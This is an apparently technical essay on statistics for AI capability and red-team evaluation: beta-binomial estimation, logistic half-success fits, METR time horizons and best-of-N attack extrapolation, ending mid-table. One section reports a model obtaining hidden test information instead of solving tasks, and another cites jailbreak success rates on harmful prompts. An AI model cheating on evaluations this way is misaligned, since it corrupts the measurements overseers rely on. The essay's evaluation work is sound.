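Suppose a model makes five attempts at each of six tasks and succeeds 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4 times. It has 6 successes in 30 attempts, so m is 20%, and the average count is 1. The squared deviations are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 9. Dividing their sum, 12, by five, one less than the number of tasks, gives S² = 2.4. If the tasks were equally hard, the variance would be 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8, so S² is 3 times as large as it would be in that case. The method of moments therefore gives ρ = (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, α = 0.2 and β = 0.8.

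For maximum likelihood, three tasks have at least one success, and one task has at least two, three and four. With s = α + β, the equations are

3/α + 1/(α + 1) + 1/(α + 2) + 1/(α + 3) = 6T

6/β + 5/(β + 1) + 5/(β + 2) + 5/(β + 3) + 3/(β + 4) = 6T

T = 1/s + 1/(s + 1) + 1/(s + 2) + 1/(s + 3) + 1/(s + 4).

The solution is α = 0.43 and β = 1.69, which makes both left-hand sides about 8.37. This gives a mean success rate of 20.3% and a ρ of 0.32. The two methods almost agree on the mean, but the moment estimate of ρ is more than 1.5 times the maximum likelihood estimate.

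The next table compares the number of tasks with each result to the numbers that the fitted models predict.

| Successes in five attempts | Observed tasks | Equally hard tasks (ρ = 0) | Method of moments (ρ = 0.5) | Maximum likelihood (ρ = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.97 | 3.68 | 3.14 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.46 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.23 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
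| 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Tasks that the model solves on every attempt are more than twice as common under the moment fit as under maximum likelihood. Such differences grow when an evaluator extrapolates from five attempts to many.

The data are only 1.36 times as probable under the maximum likelihood fit as under the moment fit, which is too small a difference to establish which fit is better. Even if all tasks are equally difficult, which makes four successes on one task look very surprising, the data are less probable than under the maximum likelihood fit by a factor of only 7.6. With the usual 95% cutoff for likelihoods, the data are compatible with any ρ from just above 0 to about 0.78. This cutoff is a large-sample approximation, and Shan (2021), in *Conservative confidence intervals for the intraclass correlation coefficient for clustered binary data*, warns that such intervals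 for ρ often have unsatisfactory coverage in small samples.

The estimates of ρ depend heavily on the task with four successes, which contributes 9 of the 12 units of squared deviation. If one of those four attempts had failed, the moment estimate would fall from 0.50 to 0.24 and the maximum likelihood estimate from 0.32 to 0.16. A single attempt can therefore change the estimate of ρ about as much as the choice of method does, or more.

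There is also more than one moment-type estimate of ρ, and *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (John, Bang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for several. An N-of-1 trial compares treatments repeatedly in a single patient, typically over seven or fewer rounds, so each patient resembles a task with a few attempts. For the six tasks, the paper's analysis-of-variance estimator, which compares the variation between tasks with the variation within them, gives ρ = 0.43. The Fleiss-Cuzick and Pearson estimators both give 0.375, as does the formula above if we calculate S² by dividing by six instead of five. Anyone who reports a moment estimate of ρ should therefore also report which formula they used.

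### Estimates at the edge

For some data sets, the moment equations have no sensible solution. If the model succeeds exactly once at each of the six tasks, S² is zero and the moment estimate of ρ is −0.25. This gives α = −1 and β = −4, but the parameters of a beta distribution must be positive. Maximum likelihood gives ρ = 0, the smallest allowed value. If the model instead succeeds five times at one task and never at the others, the moment estimate is ρ = 1.25, which is impossible for a correlation, and maximum likelihood gives ρ = 1. If all thirty attempts fail, the moment formula becomes 0/0, and every value of ρ fits the data equally well.

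Such results are common when there are few attempts. With two attempts at each of six tasks, there are few enough possible outcomes to calculate the probability of each one. Take a true mean of 20% and a true ρ of 1/3, close to the maximum likelihood fit above:

| Maximum likelihood estimate of ρ | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| None, because every attempt fails | 11% |
| Exactly 0 | 48% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 28% |
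| Exactly 1 | 13% |

When an estimate exists, it averages 0.29, close to the true value of 0.33. The bias is therefore small, but the root mean squared error is 0.37, which is larger than ρ itself. The moment estimator (with S² dividing by the number of tasks) does not solve this problem, since it gives the same values except that it can go below zero, where maximum likelihood stops.

An estimate of exactly 0 is particularly misleading, because the evaluator may take it as evidence that the tasks are equally hard and go back to the formulas for independent trials. In this example that would be the wrong conclusion almost half the time.

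Estimation can fail in more ways when a model has more parameters. Moschen and Carvalho (2023), in *Bivariate beta distribution*, study a four-parameter model for pairs of correlated proportions, which could represent the success rates of two AI models on the same tasks. The means, variances and correlation give five equations for four unknowns, which almost never have a common solution in real samples. Dropping one variance makes the equations solvable, but some of the resulting parameters may be negative, which the model doesn't allow. For example, if the average success rates are 20% and 50%, the parameters are valid only if the correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5. Two AI models that tend to fail on the same tasks could easily have a correlation above 0.5.

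### What the simulations found

Studies of intraclass correlation for binary data are the closest to red-team trials. *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data* (Ridout, Demétrio and Firth, 1999) compared many estimators in an extensive simulation and identified several useful ones. According to John and colleagues, there are now more than 25 estimators, counting minor variants, and later simulations by Paul and colleagues narrowed the list to nine. In those simulations, the simple analysis-of-variance estimator had nearly the same bias and mean squared error as a much more elaborate method that needs moments up to the fourth. Saha and Paul (2005) instead corrected the maximum likelihood estimator for its 1/n bias, and the corrected version did better than plain maximum likelihood in most of their simulations.

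Statisticians have also disagreed about extended quasi-likelihood, an approximation used when the full likelihood is unavailable. John and colleagues note that its estimate of ρ is inconsistent, but cite earlier work finding that its high efficiency in finite samples often makes up for this. Lee (2004), in *Estimating intraclass correlation for binary data using extended quasi-likelihood*, found that the original form can be inefficient when errors are correlated and proposed a generalisation that can stay efficient.

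Chen and Xiao compared four estimation methods for proportions that the analyst observes directly. They simulated samples of 5, 10 and 20 from beta distributions, with 10,000 repetitions each. The moment estimators generally had the largest bias and error. Maximum likelihood was more accurate, but its algorithm sometimes failed to converge, including in 3.7% of samples in one setting with five observations. Two new estimators that use averages of logarithms did almost exactly as well as maximum likelihood and always produced an answer. An evaluator can't apply them directly to red-team counts, because zero has no logarithm and three of the six tasks above have a success share of zero.

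In *Inflated Beta Distributions*, Ospina and Ferrari (2007) gave zeros a separate probability, which they set to 20% in their simulation. They modelled the remaining proportions with a beta distribution that had a mean of 0.1 and a precision (α + β) of 2, which corresponds to ρ = 1/3. They generated 5,000 samples at each of six sizes from 10 to 1,000.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) studies factory inspections in which two inspectors each miss some defects. Each inspector reports how many defects an item has but not which ones, so nobody knows how many defects both inspectors found. The average number of defects per item can still be estimated, because items with more defects tend to raise both counts. The moment estimator is the product of the two inspectors' average counts divided by the covariance between their counts.

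| Study | Quantity and true value | Sample size | Error of the moment estimator | Error of maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ospina and Ferrari | Mean, 0.1 | 10 | 0.064 | 0.059 |
| Ospina and Ferrari | Variance of the outcomes, 0.0256 | 10 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Ospina and Ferrari | Precision, 2 | 10 | 21.2 | 10.5 |
| Ospina and Ferrari | Precision, 2 | 20 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Ospina and Ferrari | Precision, 2 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
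| Gadrich and Katriel | Defects per item, 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Gadrich and Katriel | Defects per item, 10 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

(The errors are root mean squared errors.)

In the inspection study, maximum likelihood was closer to the true value than the moment estimator in about 70% of the simulated data sets. The moment estimator had a bias of roughly 46 divided by the number of items, or about half a defect for 100 items, while maximum likelihood had almost none. But the simulation included no samples smaller than 100 items. Gadrich and Katriel also saw the likelihood reach its maximum at the edge of the possible range when the sample was relatively small and an inspector's true detection rate was close to the edge.

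Maximum likelihood has done worse for the generalized extreme-value distribution, which hydrologists use for quantities such as the highest flood of each year. The distribution has a location, a scale and a shape parameter, and the shape determines how likely extreme values are. For some shapes, the density is infinite at the distribution's upper end, so the likelihood grows without limit as that end moves towards the largest observation. The likelihood therefore has no useful global maximum, and software has to search for a local one.

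Hosking, Wallis and Wood (1985) favoured probability-weighted moments for this distribution. These are averages that weight the observations by rank, so a single extreme value affects them less than it affects ordinary moments, which square or cube the observations. In their simulations with small and moderate samples, the estimates compared well with maximum likelihood. Martins and Stedinger (2000) answered that maximum likelihood does badly because it sometimes produces absurd values of the shape parameter, and they added a prior that keeps the shape within a realistic range. With this prior, maximum likelihood estimated extreme floods better than either kind of moments over a range of heavy-tailed shapes.

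### Means, dispersion and tails

When the analyst can observe a mean directly, the estimate of it barely depends on the method. In the six-task example, the two methods give 20.0% and 20.3%. In Ospina and Ferrari's samples of ten, the moment estimator had slightly less bias and maximum likelihood had slightly less error. The defect rate is an exception among means because the analyst can't get it from the inspectors' average counts. The analyst has to work it out from a covariance instead, which makes it harder to estimate.

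Estimates of dispersion parameters such as ρ and the precision differ much more between methods, partly because fewer data bear on them. In the six-task example, all 30 attempts contribute to the estimate of the mean, but the estimate of ρ depends on how six success rates differ from one another, and mostly on one of them. The estimate of a shape parameter depends largely on the few most extreme observations, so even a sample of several dozen may provide little information about it.

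An estimator's apparent error also depends on how the model is parameterized. In samples of ten with a true precision of 2, Ospina and Ferrari found that the estimated precision averaged 8.5 with the method of moments and 5.4 with maximum likelihood. But both methods underestimated the variance of the outcomes by only about 11%. The precision equals 1/ρ − 1, so its estimate becomes very large in any sample with little spread, and a few such samples dominate the average. Benussi and colleagues point out that removing the bias from an estimate of a parameter doesn't generally remove it from a nonlinear function of that estimate. An evaluator should therefore judge an estimator by its error in the quantity the decision depends on, which is seldom α or β.

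The results don't support a general preference for either method in small samples. Maximum likelihood was more accurate for beta distributions, even with five observations. For extreme values, probability-weighted moments did better than maximum likelihood until Martins and Stedinger added a prior to the likelihood. For intraclass correlation in binary data, simple moment-type estimators performed well compared with elaborate ones, and a bias correction improved maximum likelihood.

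A prior on ρ could help in the six-task example too, since the data alone are consistent with almost any value below 0.78. The evaluator could base it on how much success rates varied between similar tasks for earlier models. Like a prior on the success rate, it may mislead if the new model can do things earlier ones couldn't.

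## Finding the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time

The beta-binomial model treats differences between tasks as random. With a measure of difficulty, such as the time a skilled person needs for each task, the evaluator can explain some of those differences and estimate the difficulty at which the AI model succeeds half the time.

### The logistic curve

Evaluators usually put task length on a logarithmic scale, because going from one hour to two is a much bigger change than going from fifteen hours to sixteen. Let x be the number of doublings above one hour, so that tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours have x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logistic model gives the probability of success as

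p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−b(μ − x))).

Here μ is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is the slope. The odds of success are e^(b(μ − x)), so each doubling of the task length divides the odds by e^b. With b = 2, the success rate is 73% at half a doubling below μ and 27% at half a doubling above it.

Maximum likelihood sets the derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to μ and b to zero, which gives two conditions. The fitted probabilities must add up to the observed number of successes, and the sum of x times the fitted probability must equal the sum of x over the successful trials. So for this curve, maximum likelihood matches two averages, much as the method of moments does. If b is known, only the first condition remains, and the estimate of μ depends only on how many trials succeeded.

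### The Spearman-Kärber estimator

Pharmacologists have long faced the same problem when estimating the dose that kills half of a group of animals. They often do this without fitting a dose-response curve, using an estimator that Charles Spearman described in 1908 and Gustav Kärber in 1931.

The Spearman-Kärber estimator treats each trial as having a breaking point, the task length beyond which the model would fail. If 75% of trials succeed at 4 hours and 25% at 8 hours, about half of the breaking points lie between those lengths. The estimator places them at the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, does the same for every other interval, and averages all the breaking points. This estimates their mean, which equals the half-success point only if they are spread symmetrically on that scale.

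The estimator also needs tasks so easy that the model always succeeds and tasks so hard that it always fails. Hamilton, Russo and Thurston (1977) proposed a trimmed form for toxicity tests that don't cover the whole range. The analyst pools neighbouring shares that move in the wrong direction, joins the shares with straight lines, cuts off an equal fraction of the breaking points at each end, for example 10%, and averages the rest. Hamilton and colleagues recommended this method over fitting logistic curves or probit curves, which are similar but come from the normal distribution.

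The untrimmed Spearman-Kärber estimator loses little precision by ignoring the shape of the curve. Suppose an evaluator gives a model n tasks at each of many evenly spaced difficulties, d doublings apart, and the logistic model is correct. Then the estimator's variance and the large-sample variance of maximum likelihood are both close to d/(nb).

The approximation works well even for a small study. One example has four different tasks at each of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, with one trial per task, a true half-success point of 5.7 hours and b = 2. The Spearman-Kärber estimate then has almost no bias and a standard error of 0.35 doublings, or about 27% in hours. The large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.36 doublings for maximum likelihood, but it doesn't account for the 32% of such studies in which the maximum likelihood estimate of the slope is infinite.

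### A clean break between 4 and 8 hours

Suppose the model succeeds at all twelve tasks of up to 4 hours and fails at all eight of the longer ones. A steeper curve always fits these results better, because it brings the predicted success rates closer to 100% on one side and 0% on the other. For any μ between 4 and 8 hours, the likelihood approaches its highest possible value, 1, as b grows without limit. Maximum likelihood therefore gives no slope and no single half-success point. Statisticians call this separation. Software may still print an estimate, but it depends on where the algorithm stopped.

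The Spearman-Kärber estimator puts every breaking point between 4 and 8 hours and returns the midpoint on the logarithmic scale, √(4 × 8), or about 5.7 hours. This is a sensible guess, but its usual standard error is zero because the success share is 0% or 100% at every length. That greatly overstates the precision, since even if the true success rate at 4 hours were only 50%, the model would still complete all four tasks of that length 6% of the time.

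Separation also occurs when only one task length has mixed results. If the model succeeds at every task shorter than 4 hours and fails at every longer one, maximum likelihood puts the half-success point at exactly 4 hours, whether the model succeeded at one of the four 4-hour tasks or at three. The simpler Spearman-Kärber estimate does reflect that difference, giving 3.4 hours with one success and 4.8 hours with three.

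David Firth's penalised likelihood (1993) is a common remedy for infinite slope estimates. It adds to the log-likelihood half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information, which measures how precisely the data determine the parameters. As the curve becomes steeper, the predicted success rates approach 0% or 100%, the information approaches zero and the penalty grows without limit, so the slope stays finite. For a single success rate, Firth's method amounts to adding half a success and half a failure.

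With the clean break, Firth's method gives a half-success point of 5.7 hours and a slope of about 4.1. The fitted success rate is 88% at 4 hours and 12% at 8 hours, which is more believable than a jump from 100% to 0%. But Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2017) showed that the method pulls predicted probabilities towards one half, especially when one outcome is rare. It can therefore overstate how often a model succeeds when successes are rare.

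### Berkson's case against maximum likelihood

Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, argued for decades that maximum likelihood was not the best way to fit a logistic curve. He preferred minimum logit chi-square, which converts the success share at each dose to log-odds and fits a weighted straight line. In 1955 he calculated how both methods behave in experiments with three doses and ten animals at each. His method had the smaller mean squared error, even though the two are equally good in large samples. He restated the case in 1980 in a paper called *Minimum Chi-Square, Not Maximum Likelihood!*

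C. R. Rao's theory of second-order efficiency, from the early 1960s, offers one reply to Berkson. If the analyst corrects both estimators to have the same bias, the error of maximum likelihood is no larger than the other estimator's, up to terms of order 1/n². On this view, Berkson showed that some bias can help in small samples, as it did for the estimator with one added success and one added failure, but not that maximum likelihood wastes information.

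The other problem is that shares of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds. Berkson replaced them with 1/(2n) and 1 − 1/(2n). The replacements matter little if most doses have mixed results, but in the clean-break example every share is 0% or 100%, so the fit depends entirely on the replacement values of 12.5% and 87.5%. Minimum logit chi-square then gives a half-success point of 5.0 hours and a success rate of only 60% at 4 hours, where the model succeeded at all four tasks. With one trial at each difficulty, both replacements would be 50%, so the method would be useless. I think Berkson's result is a good reason to correct the bias of maximum likelihood, but not to use minimum logit chi-square on red-team trials.

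### When the hardest tasks are too easy

Suppose the model succeeds at 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 of the four tasks at the five lengths, so half of its trials succeed at 16 hours, the longest length. The Spearman-Kärber estimator needs a length at which the success share is zero, but half of the breaking points lie beyond 16 hours. If the evaluator assumes that the model would fail every 32-hour task, the estimate is 9.5 hours. If the success share reaches zero only at 64 hours, the estimate is 11.3 hours. The trimmed form works only with the maximum trim of 50%, which uses just the point where the success share reaches one half. Its estimate is 16 hours, based on the four tasks at that length.

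Maximum likelihood puts the half-success point at 17.7 hours, slightly beyond the longest task, with a slope of 0.59. That figure is misleadingly precise, because the usual likelihood test can't reject a flat line with a 75% success rate at every length, and such a line never reaches 50%. The 95% likelihood interval for the half-success point starts at about 5 hours and has no upper end.

Firth's method can't replace the missing harder tasks. A prior on the slope can help if earlier models provide a good basis for one. If the evaluator fixes the slope at 1, the estimate falls to 11.7 hours, with an approximate 95% interval of 5 to 26 hours. The upper end of this interval comes from the assumed slope, so the evaluator should report how the upper end changes with other plausible slopes.

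### Guesses and lapses

Researchers who study perception fit similar curves to find, for example, the faintest light a person can see. Their participants sometimes guess correctly, and sometimes blink and miss an obvious stimulus. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005), in *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions*, describe the standard model, which adds a guessing rate g and a lapse rate λ to the basic curve F(x):

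probability of a correct answer = (1 − λ)[g + (1 − g)F(x)] + λg.

If a participant chooses between four answers, g is 25%, and the observed success rate never falls far below that. At the difficulty where half the answers are correct, F is then only one third. An evaluator who uses multiple-choice questions needs to decide whether to report that difficulty or the one where F is one half.

For open-ended tasks, g is usually close to zero, but a model may still lapse, failing an easy task because it misreads an instruction or because a tool crashes. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, found that ignoring lapses can seriously bias the estimated parameters.

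Suppose the model in the clean-break example also fails one of the four one-hour tasks. Without a lapse rate, maximum likelihood gives a half-success point of 4.8 hours. The fitted curve predicts a success rate of 60% at 4 hours, where the model always succeeded, and 23% at 8 hours, where it always failed. The logistic curve has to be shallow because a steep one would make the failure at one hour almost impossible. With a free lapse rate, the maximum-likelihood fit treats the failure as a lapse. The estimate of λ is then 1 in 12, and any breaking point between 4 and 8 hours again fits equally well. The Spearman-Kärber estimator trimmed by 10% gives 5.5 hours, so trimming also removes most of the failure's effect.

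When the tasks are too easy, lapses can instead raise the estimate. In the second example, the model failed one 2-hour and one 4-hour task. If it had succeeded at both, the estimated half-success point would have fallen from 17.7 to 14.9 hours, because the fitted curve would have been steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

Twenty trials are seldom enough to distinguish a lapse from a shallow curve. Wichmann and Hill constrain the parameters. Kuss and colleagues use priors, and in their comparison the Bayesian approach gave better results than maximum likelihood with bootstrap intervals. The data sets they describe as small have between 50 and 1,000 trials per curve, so the choice of prior probably matters even more for a typical red-team study.

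### Choosing the next difficulty

An evaluator can learn more from a few trials by choosing their difficulty well. A trial's information about the half-success point is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success, so a trial with a 50% chance of success is about five times as informative as one with a 95% chance. If all twenty trials in the earlier study were at the true half-success point, the standard error would fall from about 0.35 to 0.22 doublings. An evaluator can't do this exactly without already knowing that point, but can use a sequential design to try to get close.

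In 1948, Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood described the up-and-down method for testing explosives. The next task is one step harder after a success and one step easier after a failure, so the trials gather around the half-success point. The step size limits how precisely the method can locate that point. For example, if each step doubles or halves the task length, and the model always succeeds at 4-hour tasks and always fails at 8-hour tasks, the trials alternate between those two lengths.

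Barry Neyer's method (1994) chooses the steps as it goes. It first searches for a range that contains both successes and failures, and then narrows it until the results overlap, meaning that the model has failed a task easier than one it has solved. For example, if the model has solved every task up to 4 hours long and failed every task of 8 hours or more, a sensible next task would take about 5.7 hours. Once the results overlap, maximum likelihood has a finite solution, and the method places each trial where it adds most to the determinant of the Fisher information. For a logistic curve, the best two difficulties for estimating both parameters are those with success rates of about 82% and 18%.

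Kuss and colleagues note that trials placed to find a single point, as in these designs, are poorly placed for estimating the whole curve. This matters if the evaluator later needs the difficulty at which the model succeeds 5% of the time. Evaluators also can't adjust the difficulty of an AI task as easily as the strength of a stimulus. They need a separate task for each length, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a half-success point of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who repeated one task near the half-success point would learn little about the others, so each step should use new tasks where possible.

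### How METR fits its time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known half-success point for AI models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into roughly 80 families. METR measures how long each task takes humans by the geometric mean time of successful attempts, or estimates it where there are none. Each model usually attempts each task six to eight times.

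METR fits a separate logistic curve to each model's results by maximum likelihood. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. For the confidence interval, it resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time.

Few of the tasks are near the half-success point of a leading model. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the 1-to-4-hour range, which was decisive for the models of 2025. It also notes that METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes, although the model succeeded at about 60% of the 1-to-2-hour tasks. The model failed all the 2-to-4-hour tasks, which pulled the logistic curve down.

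By 2026 the main problem was the lack of harder tasks. No task in METR's suite takes more than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. As in the second worked example, the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so the data do little to limit how high the estimate can go.

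The fitted slope for Opus 4.6 is also shallow. METR's figures imply that the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 1 hour and 10 minutes, so each doubling of task length divides its odds of success by only about 1.5. On that curve, it would still succeed at 37% of 30-hour tasks, and its success rate wouldn't fall to 5% until tasks took about 1,700 hours, nearly a year of full-time work. That last figure isn't credible, but it shows why a time horizon is little help in assessing threats in which an attacker needs only an occasional success.

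### What changed in March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had been adding a penalty on the square of the slope, which made every curve shallower than the maximum likelihood fit. The penalty raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, and removing it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Later that month, METR examined how much other choices matter:

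| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count all tasks under 15 minutes as successes | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 9 hours |
| Use other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out the public tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 12.0 to 7.2 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | Roughly 25% to 40% lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |

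The change to the short tasks is an example of the lapse problem in real data. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon of a model near the end of the suite. METR also tried multiplying the logistic curve by 0.995, which corresponds to a lapse rate of 0.5%.

The drop from leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from a handful of optimisation tasks, including four on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Even if those scores are legitimate, the result depends heavily on how many tasks of that kind the suite contains. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for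 GPT-5 rose by 55% (METR, 2026).

Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. METR calculates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of 4. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated on average, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated.

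One of METR's comparisons supports using a prior on the slope. When METR left out one task family at a time and predicted its results, the model with the same slope for every AI system did best. Estimating a separate slope for each system added noise that outweighed any improvement in fit. But with a common slope and the same tasks, a system's horizon depends only on its weighted number of successes. This partly supports the complaint in *How to game the METR plot* that horizons may add little to plain benchmark accuracy. Horizons do convert accuracy into more meaningful units, as long as the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI.

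*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve and item-response theory, which estimates a task's difficulty from which systems solve it. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but outside that range it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

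### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some runs, for example, the model got hold of hidden test information instead of solving the task. The estimated horizon depended on how METR scored these runs:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
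|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

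The first value isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound, even though a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. In a logistic fit, extra failures on easy tasks can raise the half-success point, as they did in the second worked example, so the effect of counting cheating as failure depends on which tasks the model cheated on. METR relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

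### Longer tasks and later updates

In May 2026 METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Other task suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model on tasks it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. The model solved nearly all of them, and its horizon could only be placed between 8 minutes and 1 hour.

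On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

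Longer tasks fill in the missing upper end of the curve, but their lengths are harder to establish. Newsroom America describes the human times for the new tasks as estimates, and in METR's March analysis estimated times were less accurate than measured ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people can't finish. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

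The trend is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. But if an evaluator sets a fixed limit, such as 40 hours, a 30% error in the horizon can decide whether a model appears to have crossed it.

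## Predicting success over many attempts from a few

Someone who misuses an AI model can usually try again easily after a failure, perhaps hundreds or thousands of times. An evaluator may have to predict that person's chance of succeeding within N attempts from only five or ten attempts at each task.

The success rate of a single trial understates the chance of at least one success over many attempts, by an amount that depends on how much success rates vary between tasks. It can also be a poor guide to which attack is more dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with 159 harmful prompts as the tasks. The paper's fitted parameters imply that one method succeeds in about 27% of single attempts and another in about 15%. The second method was ahead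 by the fifteenth attempt, and within 1,000 attempts it succeeded on 93% of the tasks, compared with 75% for the first.

### Tasks with success rates near zero

A model that makes 100 independent attempts at a task will almost certainly succeed at least once, whether its success rate per attempt is 20% or 80%. At lower rates, the chance of success varies much more. It is about 95% if the rate is 3%, but only about 10% if the rate is 0.1%. The share of tasks that remain unsolved after N attempts is therefore roughly the share with success rates below 1/N.

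Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this to explain why failures decline more slowly on average across many tasks than on a single task. On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, N. Earlier studies that averaged over many tasks found a much slower decline, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate was proportional to a power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues found the exponential decline on every one of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. The average declines more slowly because the easy tasks succeed early, and the remaining failures come from tasks with ever lower success rates.

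They also proved that, for large N, the unsolved share follows a power law proportional to N^(−b) if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Meta's Llama 3 8B was an exception that fits the theory. Its unsolved share fell faster than any power law because the attack eventually succeeded on every harmful prompt, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the average decline.

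A new set of red-team tasks may not follow a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark designers choose tasks of varied difficulty and partly because researchers are more interested in results that show a neat pattern.

### The beta-binomial formula

In the beta-binomial model with parameters α and β, the first attempt at a task fails with probability β/(α + β). That failure is evidence that the task is hard, and by the updating rule for beta distributions, each failure adds 1 to β. After j failures, the next attempt therefore fails with probability (β + j)/(α + β + j). Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all N attempts fail:

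β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

The probability of at least one success within N attempts is 1 minus this product. The product equals Γ(α + β)Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + N)], where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.

To see what happens for large N, write each factor as 1 − α/(α + β + j). Its logarithm is close to −α/j when j is large. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N grows like the logarithm of N, so the logarithm of the whole product falls like −α log N. This gives the power law

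success within N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

Feng and colleagues derive the same law and calculate that its error is below about one percentage point for 20 or more attempts, provided α is below 1 and β is below 2. For fewer attempts or larger β, they replace N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which is more accurate.

The parameter α sets how quickly the unsolved share falls as attempts increase. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unsolved share by 10^(−α), which is 10% for α = 1 but 63% for α = 0.2. A low α means many tasks have success rates very close to zero, so extra attempts solve few more of them. The parameter β affects only the constant C. The effect of an error in α therefore grows as the evaluator extrapolates further, while an error in β changes the unsolved share by roughly the same proportion at every large N.

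### Six tasks and 100 attempts

In the earlier example, a model made five attempts at each of six tasks and succeeded 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 4 times. To estimate what share of such tasks the model would solve within 100 attempts, the evaluator can use each task's observed rate (0%, 20% or 80%) to calculate its chance of being solved in that many attempts, then average the six results. The evaluator can also put either beta-binomial fit into the formula, using α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 from the method of moments or α = 0.43 and β = 1.69 from maximum likelihood. A third option is to pool the trials and use the overall rate of 20% for every task.

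| Attempts | Each task's own rate | Method of moments | Maximum likelihood | One pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
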